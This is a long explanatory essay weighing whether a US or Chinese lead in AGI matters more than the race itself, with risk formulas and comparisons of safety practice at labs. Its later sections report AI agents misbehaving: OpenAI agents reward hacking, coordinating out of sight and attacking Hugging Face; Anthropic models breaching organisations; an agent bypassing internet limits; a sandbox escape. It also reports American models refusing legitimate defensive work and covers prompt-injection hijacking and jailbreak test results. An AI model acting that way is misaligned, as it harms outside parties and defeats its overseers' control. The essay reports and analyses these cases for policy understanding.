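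Shih draws a less reassuring lesson from the same period, when experts told the leadership that American mRNA vaccines were better. The leadership believed them but sold only Chinese vaccines at home, to support state-owned drug companies. He thinks the party will accept deaths and slower growth to avoid giving up power, even when its survival isn't at stake. If its experts warned that a leading Chinese model was dangerous, the party might protect that model for the same reasons it protected the vaccine makers, especially if stopping work on it would leave the United States ahead.

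The party's fear makes it more likely to halt an AI that visibly threatens its rule. It is much less clear that the party would halt a useful system over a technical warning, which is the case that matters most for loss of control. Beijing could demonstrate that willingness by stopping a major training run because the model showed signs of deceiving its developers.

### Sharing the wealth

Some people would prefer a Chinese AGI even if it were no safer, because they expect China to share the wealth more widely. In a discussion among effective altruists, one person imagined an open-minded Chinese citizen making this case. The citizen grew up in a village without electricity, is now a software engineer, and thinks the Chinese government has done more for its people over the past 30 years than the American government has for Americans. The citizen sees markets as a means to "wealthy communism"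 and thinks AGI could finally provide the wealth.

A participant who grew up in Hong Kong added that China has made "common prosperity" a stated goal and has limited the power of billionaires before, while American corporations might oppose the taxes needed to give everyone a basic income. The June essayist similarly noted that the United States has had the world's largest economy for decades and still shares its wealth unequally. The essayist expects AI to help lock in an American oligarchy, though perhaps one preferable to China's.

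Another participant objected that the party had impoverished China before 1979, so much of the later growth came from a very low base and from ending terrible policies. Someone else thought this was unfair, since China's income per person in the late 1970s was a fraction of the sub-Saharan African average, and catching up took extensive reforms of a kind that went badly in Russia. But South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast, first under right-wing dictatorships and then, at least in South Korea's case, under democracy. So although China's growth was extraordinary for a country of its size, it doesn't show that one-party communist rule is especially good at making people rich.

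It also doesn't show that the party shares wealth well. Shih told Patel that many Chinese migrant workers barely get by and that many old people receive only very basic care. Some local governments leave teachers and civil servants unpaid for four or five months a year, while the state spends heavily on defence, AI and other technology. Bank savings are heavily concentrated in the richest tenth of households. Shih thinks China could cut military and industrial spending to pay for better welfare, but he doesn't expect the present government will ever do it.

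Limiting billionaires also doesn't necessarily help the poor. A party that wants no rivals has a reason to restrain rich owners even if it doesn't redistribute their money. Xinhua reports that the October guidelines do call for changes to how China distributes income as AI spreads, and a serious programme of that kind would be better evidence than the slogan.

AGI might also weaken either country's reasons to share wealth. One participant worried that once machines do the work, elites anywhere could invest in their automated economy and leave everyone else to starve. China's record since 1979 is weak evidence of what the party would do then, because China grew rich while its economy depended on hundreds of millions of workers. The American government would have a reason to share that the party lacks, but only if it still faced free elections.

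### The view from other countries

Most people are citizens of neither country, and many of them have no obvious reason to want either to win. The June essayist cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapprove of each country than approve of it. As a citizen of an American ally, the essayist would still "probably" be happier with an American win, but can see why a great many people would feel differently.

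In the effective altruists' discussion, an Indonesian participant thought American crimes abroad might be worse than China's, citing the massacres of 1965. An Australian disliked both options, criticising the United States for its inequality, prisons and health care. They credited China with green ambitions and an interest in social harmony, but said that this turns into oppression. They would rather risk an AI that nobody controls. Another participant replied that most people living in China or the United States would disagree, judging by what they say and do.

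The Gallup result fits the idea that neither country deserves the world's trust, but it can't show whether people would choose American or Chinese AGI if they had to. Someone might dislike American foreign policy and still be more afraid of permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party.

The participant from Hong Kong asked which humans an AGI would take care of. A nationalist project might favour its own citizens, and a capitalist one might favour its investors. A farmer in Indonesia is probably neither, so even a generous Chinese welfare state might do no more for her than an American company would.

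## The case that the race matters more than the winner

An AI that nobody could control would threaten everyone equally, whether it was built in China or the United States. Some people conclude that the race itself is the main danger, because it makes both countries more likely to build such a system.

### A race both sides can lose

Max Tegmark makes this argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his attack on Amodei's "entente" strategy. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the AGI race a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it. If the West races, he thinks China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

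Tegmark would rather have "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals such as developing medicines. He would not allow AGI until its developers could show in numbers how safe it was, as the makers of jet engines already must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. But a country that bans an unsafe drug doesn't have to worry that a rival will use the drug to dominate it. His plan therefore depends on both governments believing that an AGI would escape its owner's control.

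Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the book for one reason to worry. Training rewards an AI for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so an AI with the wrong goals could do well in training and act very differently afterwards. Rendall and colleagues think the risk is high enough to make racing foolish, though they don't consider disaster certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

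They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. But the story could come true if it persuades China that it has to race.

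There is some evidence on the other side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That shows what one company wants, but Beijing's rationing of Nvidia chips suggests that the government has other priorities as well.

### Who should flip the coin?

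In a discussion among effective altruists, David Manheim compared the race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. He said he didn't really care which side was hitting the accelerator if he was stuck in one of the cars. Isaac Dunn took him to mean that superintelligence was nearly certain to cause extinction. Dunn thought that if it wasn't, it was worth considering who might end up controlling superintelligence.

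Manheim replied that his argument didn't depend on extinction being certain. Even if superintelligence developed today had only a 50% chance of causing extinction, he thought it was a mistake to discuss who should develop it, because nobody should. Dunn agreed that a 50% risk was unacceptable, and that even a much smaller one would be.

Manheim asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, while Dunn asked who should control it if someone does. A person who could stop both countries would only need to answer Manheim's question. But an American official who can only speed up or slow down American development has to consider both questions and know how much extra risk of losing control is worth accepting for a better chance that the United States leads.

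### How much risk a better chance of winning is worth

Let *p* be the chance of losing control, whoever leads, and let *q* be the chance that the United States leads. Give a controlled American AGI a value of 1, a controlled Chinese AGI a value of *v*, and a loss of control a value of 0. The expected value, meaning the average of these outcomes weighted by their chances, is then:

(1 − *p*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*]

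The part in square brackets is the average value of AGI if someone controls it, and 1 − *p* is the chance that someone does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises *q* from 0.7 to 0.9, *p* is 0.10 without a race, and *v* is 0.5. The expected value without racing is 0.90 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.765. With racing it is (1 − *p*) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.95 × (1 − *p*). Racing therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* with racing is below about 0.195.

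If *v* is 0.9, *p* has to stay below about 0.118, so someone who thinks a controlled Chinese AGI would be nearly as good as an American one should accept less than two extra percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks it would be worthless would set *v* at 0, which raises the limit to 0.30, and could accept up to twenty extra points. Someone who considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction would choose a negative *v*. At −0.5, the limit rises to about 0.42.

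Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid losing to China. In the Cold War, people who said "better dead than Red" similarly considered defeat worse than the risk of nuclear war.

A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* thought this was a crux between Tegmark and Amodei. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of AI doom at 5 to 25 percent, but suspected he would put more or less eternal authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it.

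The winner matters less as *p* rises. If *p* started at 0.9 instead of 0.10, with *v* at 0.5, the same improvement in America's chances would justify only about one extra percentage point of risk. The part of Manheim's argument that still holds under uncertainty is that trying to decide who will control AGI justifies less risk when it is less likely that anyone will.

### If one country's project is riskier

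The formula assumes that both countries are equally likely to lose control. If *a* is the American risk and *c* is the Chinese risk, the expected value becomes:

*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*v*

The table shows how many percentage points racing could add to both countries' risks before it did more harm than good. As before, racing raises *q* from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Value of a controlled Chinese AGI | Both risks start at 10% | American 10%, Chinese 20% | American 20%, Chinese 10% |
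|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | None |

Differences in safety matter most to people who see little difference between the two countries' rulers. When *v* is 0.9, the extra danger worth accepting in order to race doubles if the Chinese project is riskier. If the American project is riskier, there is no case for racing, even if the race itself adds no danger. When *v* is 0, it hardly matters whose developers are more careful.

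The blogger niplav (2024), in *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, used a simulation to compare a race between the United States and China with a scenario in which only China tries to build AGI. The assumed chance of an existential catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States wins the race, 20 percent if China wins it, and 15 percent if China builds AGI without a race. On a scale where a success by a joint international project is worth 1, an American success is worth 0.95, a Chinese success in a race 0.8, and a Chinese success without a race 0.85.

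To niplav's surprise, racing came out ahead. With average values, an American win is worth 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, a Chinese win 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and China without a race 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. On these numbers, racing is better if the United States has more than about a 38 percent chance of winning. Campaigning for the joint project beat racing if the campaign had a 20 percent chance of success, but not if the chance was 10 percent.

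The result depends heavily on the assumed risks, which niplav chose to suit the median reader. Niplav's own estimates were about 60 percent, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45 percent without one. If those figures apply to both countries, racing is worse even when the United States is certain to win, because racing yields 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and not racing yields 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.47.

*China won't win the AI race* (2026) concedes that one can choose estimates that justify racing if the countries can't coordinate. But it calls this "tremendously regretful" and says people should look for a way out. One reader of niplav's post made the related objection that the simulation leaves out how each country's choice depends on the other's, although both might prefer to go slowly.

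### What each country would do if the other stopped

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to stop racing if it could be sure that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both assumptions are true, a race could threaten a state's survival by leading to war or a loss of control over the superintelligence.

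*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies rush to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off on average. If waiting doesn't lower a company's chance of total loss, the company might as well try to win. A higher risk reduces the expected payoff from racing but gives no company a reason to stop.

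In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the risk. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and maximize safety. When the states are nearly level and don't consider a catastrophe much worse than losing, both race. If they consider it worse than that, each will pause provided that the other does, and if they consider it bad enough, each will pause whatever the other does. When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

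Much therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer. An American pause achieves little if China would build the same dangerous system a few months later anyway. But ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs depend on American models to learn from. If so, a pause could slow down both countries.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think a close race is the best reason for a truce. They imagine a 10-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race.

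This is compatible with the finding that countries are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. A truce would be most valuable then, but each country would also be most afraid to stop alone. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint laboratory that would give both countries the best AI at the same time, though they admit that each would worry that the other was racing in secret.

### Spending a lead on safety

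A country with a large enough lead might not need a truce, because it could slow down without its rival's agreement. This is partly why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to have such a lead. If racing produced one and the extra time reduced *p* from 0.10 to 0.05, racing would be worthwhile even to someone who didn't care which country won.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a developer might have about a 50 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it devoted just 5 percent more of its resources to safety than its short-term commercial interests justified. That would be a large improvement for someone who expects a takeover by default, although the odds would still be those of Manheim's coin flip.

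But the leader would have to choose to stop while its rivals caught up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning it, and what good it is to reach AGI first and then do nothing while others reach it too. Someone who has argued for years that every month counts may find it hard to give up six months.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes the American government will care about safety when the time comes. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment while pursuing "global AI dominance". The leading lab also may not be able to use its country's whole lead to pause. If OpenAI is six months ahead of the best Chinese lab but only weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can't pause for six months without falling behind Anthropic, unless the government or an agreement makes its American rivals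 pause too. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so competition doesn't rule out every delay.

Trying to extend the lead could also make China less careful. Chinese leaders might take chip controls as proof that the United States wants to dominate them and respond by putting more money into AGI and less time into testing it. In the formula, *p* would rise and *q* might rise less than Washington hoped.

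Chip controls could make China more determined to race, but its shortage of chips would still limit its response. The controls are more likely to improve safety if the lost computing power slows China more than the provocation speeds it up, and if Americans use the extra time to work on safety.

The United States could also reduce the danger without extending its lead. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

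### The size of the lead and the risk of war

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the danger would grow if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage.

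*Please don't win the AI race* asks readers to imagine the United States in second place. In this story, Congress is so afraid of totalitarian AI that it agrees to demand that China stop developing AI, and to launch a nuclear strike if China doesn't quickly comply. It is only a story, but an American who finds the decision understandable should expect some Chinese officials to reason the same way about an American lead.

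A narrow lead brings other dangers. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and enter a war that both expect to win. Both might also hand more military decisions to machines, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. A wide lead would remove some doubt about who was ahead, but it would give the weaker side more reason to fear for its nuclear weapons. The worst case may be a lead that is growing quickly but isn't yet decisive, because the weaker side would know that its chances were getting worse and might still be able to act.

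James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Such protection would remove much of the reason to strike first, but only if leaders believed in it. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China.

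Even a small risk of war weakens the case for racing. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and racing adds a 5 percent chance of a war that destroys everything of value in the formula. The highest *p* at which racing is still worthwhile then falls from about 0.195 to about 0.152.

### Why a Chinese lead would probably be narrow

Because China would have to catch up first, any lead it gained would probably be small. Suppose the American lead when AGI arrives follows a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of six months. China would then be ahead about 16 percent of the time, by about three months on average. When the United States was ahead, its lead would average nearly eight months.

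A Chinese lead would therefore be a bad sign for safety even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. One participant in an online discussion attributed about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and the rest to a worse future under human control. The participant added that some of the extra takeover risk probably came from the race being close.

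Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent if China wins and 10 percent if the United States wins may be imagining a different race in each case. To compare the developers themselves, they would need to imagine both countries with the same lead. An American lab that was three months ahead would have as little time for safety work as a Chinese lab with the same lead.

A long halt in American development could still give China a wide lead. China would then have time to work on safety, but the same doubts would apply about whether its leaders would use it that way.

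## Safety practice at Chinese and American developers

Nobody has seen how a Chinese developer behaves with a large lead, so predictions have to start from what Chinese developers do now. They publish much less about safety than the leading American companies do, and their models are usually easier to misuse. But the most serious accidents reported in 2026 happened at American companies.

### Grades for nine companies

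The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade them. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects whistleblowers, grouped into six areas. The experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades within each area and across areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

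Four of the six areas appear below. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
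| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 points and the three Chinese companies about 0.7. But the gap between Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI is nearly twice as large as the gap between the two countries' averages, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. If these grades are accurate, it matters a good deal which American company leads.

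It's unclear how far to trust these results, because companies choose what to publish and the institute admits that it's hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. This probably hurts the Chinese companies most, because they answer mainly to regulators, while American companies are more used to setting their own rules and publishing them. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation. It also sent every company a survey, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return it, compared with four of the five American companies.

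The grades for each area fit this explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where grading relies heavily on outsiders' tests of the models, and they beat both Meta and xAI there. They failed risk assessment, where it is hard to tell a company that tests its models privately from one that doesn't test them. But a company can do well on current harms and still have no idea how it would control AGI. The experts described leaving this problem entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

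### Promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one when the institute collected its evidence. The institute didn't grade Moonshot or ByteDance. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has written a framework with Concordia AI, but that framework doesn't bind any of the companies.

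The American frameworks are weaker than their length suggests. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind hasn't made clear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds for dangerous abilities but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

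Some of these companies now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. Such a promise is least useful in a close race. So the American advantage on frameworks comes more from testing and publishing than from any firm commitment to stop.

According to the China Media Project, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary signed a safety pledge in December 2024 that proposed a system for testing models during development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", but the China Media Project regards the agreement suggested by the pledge as imagined. The Chinese term for AI safety can also mean security, so a company could keep a promise to test for "safety" without checking whether its model deceives its operators.

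### Who does the research

Research on these problems in China has grown, though much of it is done outside the companies. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over a six-month period. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of the papers. Their subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. The tests bear directly on loss of control, while the other subjects mostly concern what a person could do with a model.

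ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that technical research was still growing in late 2026, but independent safety work has "basically no money". Outside a few jobs and poorly funded doctoral programmes, people in China who worry about AI can't easily make a career of safety work. This limits how many people can examine the companies from outside. It also means the number of papers could rise with little change in how companies train and test their models.

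Loss of control hasn't been the top concern of official researchers either. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks it unlikely in the near term. Official researchers are evidently willing to criticise Chinese models, at least over misuse, since the same think tank tested Chinese coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against helping hackers.

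### Easier to hijack

Testing the models themselves avoids some of the problems with judging companies by their documents. The best-known result comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models for agent hijacking in September 2025. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sorting someone's email. CAISI explains that in a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in a website, email or other material the agent will read, to make it obey them instead of its user.

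NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

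The American government wasn't a neutral judge. Its commerce secretary introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But the differences are large, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and check the results.

Hijacking also differs from losing control to the AI, because a hijacked agent is obeying a human attacker. The result is better evidence of less careful security work at DeepSeek than of its models having their own goals.

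By July 2026 another Chinese company had done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. Attackers tried to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in one of three places. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

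CAISI then used an automated system to keep generating new attacks, though it tested only one task and hid the attacks in only one place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. Chinese models therefore don't all have to share the weakness DeepSeek had in 2025. CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the problem.

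GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without saying anything obviously malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

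Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similar gaps in its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that they didn't stop the model from attempting to build attacks or break into simulated networks. On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished in one of ten attempts. So Kimi K3 was less capable than those models, but it was easier to get its help with an attack.

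Part of this difference comes from how the companies release their models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the test left out any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models with the filters that their developers apply to the public versions. The comparison fairly reflects what a hacker would face, because a hacker can download GLM-5.2 too. But Z.ai might have built good filters that this test could not detect.

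Concordia AI, which is based in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the monitor tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

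These trends suggest that refusals can improve without progress on keeping an AI under control. Better refusals account for much of the American advantage in CAISI's tests. The trends are across the whole field, though, so they don't show which country's developers are safer.

### What a company can't take back

A company can't withdraw an open-weight model if it discovers a danger after release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it admitted that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights came out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

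A company that releases weights therefore needs to find the dangers beforehand. Yet the Chinese companies that release weights the most publish the least about how they look for dangers. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open-weight systems, so one careful company can't do much about the risk alone. If it holds back a model with a dangerous ability, any of the others could still release one with the same ability.

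Openness also has advantages for safety. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, change it and repeat each other's tests without asking the developer. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to find the weaknesses in GLM-5.2. Outsiders can usually only send a closed model questions and look at the answers, unless the company grants them more access.

Defenders have used this freedom in an emergency. When Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, wanted to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, American models refused to help because the work resembled hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* explains that attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work, which makes American companies hesitate to relax their safeguards even for real defenders.

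Chinese practice would matter even if an American company built AGI first, because people all over the world build on Chinese models. The research firm Trivium estimates in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one. Many Chinese labs themselves began by building on an American model, Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

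### China becomes more cautious about release

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs in the meantime. The model had already found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that openness attracts attention, investors and engineers, and lets others run the model when a company is short of chips. By waiting, Z.ai put off some of these benefits for the sake of security. The 2024 pledge is not evidence of any such sacrifice. But a delay only gives defenders time to repair their software, and Z.ai still has no control over the model after release.

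Moonshot, by contrast, released Kimi K3's weights after the British and American testers had found that the safeguards didn't prevent offensive cyber work, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In late October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was limiting its help with hacking. If those limits apply only to Moonshot's own service, they won't affect anyone who already has a copy of the model.

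The government has also begun to intervene. From June 2026, officials discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable ones inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* likewise expected rules to vary with a model's risk. New export controls followed in October, and Concordia's analysis predicted in its title that they were "not the end of open weight".

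An export control that keeps a model inside China may stop foreign criminals from using it, but it does nothing to keep the model under its developer's control. It could also make the safety of Chinese AI harder to judge. If China someday kept its strongest models at home, CAISI and other foreign researchers could no longer download them and would have to rely on what Chinese companies and officials chose to tell them.

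### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside evaluators. In July 2026, a month after the index's cutoff for evidence, one of OpenAI's tests went badly wrong.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked, more than trying to steal the answers.

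OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary cause. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that this happens when an AI finds an unintended way to raise its score without doing the task properly. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It found it could beat human players' scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race. The agents of 2026 were also pursuing a score, but they could break into other people's computers to get it.

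The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For about a week after the attack ended, the company didn't know what its agents had done. It could still contain them once it found out, so the loss of control was temporary. A more capable group of agents might have used that week to copy themselves elsewhere.

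Anthropic has had this problem too. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

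Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades in the index. The grades still have some value despite the companies' accidents, because a company that tests dangerous abilities thoroughly gives its agents more chances to do something dangerous. A company that never ran such tests would avoid this kind of accident but know less about its models. However, the accidents show that good documentation and extensive testing don't guarantee that the tests are secure.

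### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

No Chinese developer has reported anything comparable. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese labs' technical papers for accidents. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed their developers' infrastructure. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation.

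Developers in both countries face the same underlying problem. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking can't be patched like an ordinary bug and is an "inevitable consequence" of training hard on an imperfect measure. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-authored a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

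The Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, during a hacking test. The Korea Times attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American organisation. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* seems to report the same episode and describes the sandbox as one used by AISI.

Chinese models may have caused fewer accidents because they are less capable. An agent that can't break into Hugging Face won't do so, however careless its developer is. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the dangers Americans were debating, and said that developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Learning about the risks that way would be alarming, but his explanation is plausible. In the British and American tests, the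 strongest models took complete control of their target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

That explanation won't hold for long. Opus 4.7 was among the Anthropic models that broke into real organisations, and GLM-5.3 beat the newer Opus 4.8 on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. Coding skill isn't the same as hacking skill, and developers present their own models favourably, but some Chinese agents are probably now approaching the level at which American ones began to cause trouble. If Chinese labs go another year without a serious accident, greater care will become a more likely explanation, provided that the public would hear of one.

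A serious AI accident at a Chinese company might not become public. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule on public disclosure either, as Colville notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents anyway. Chinese companies may have less freedom to do the same. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, but the list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks a major accident could turn Beijing against open release. Judging by its response to COVID, she expects Beijing would withhold information about what had happened.

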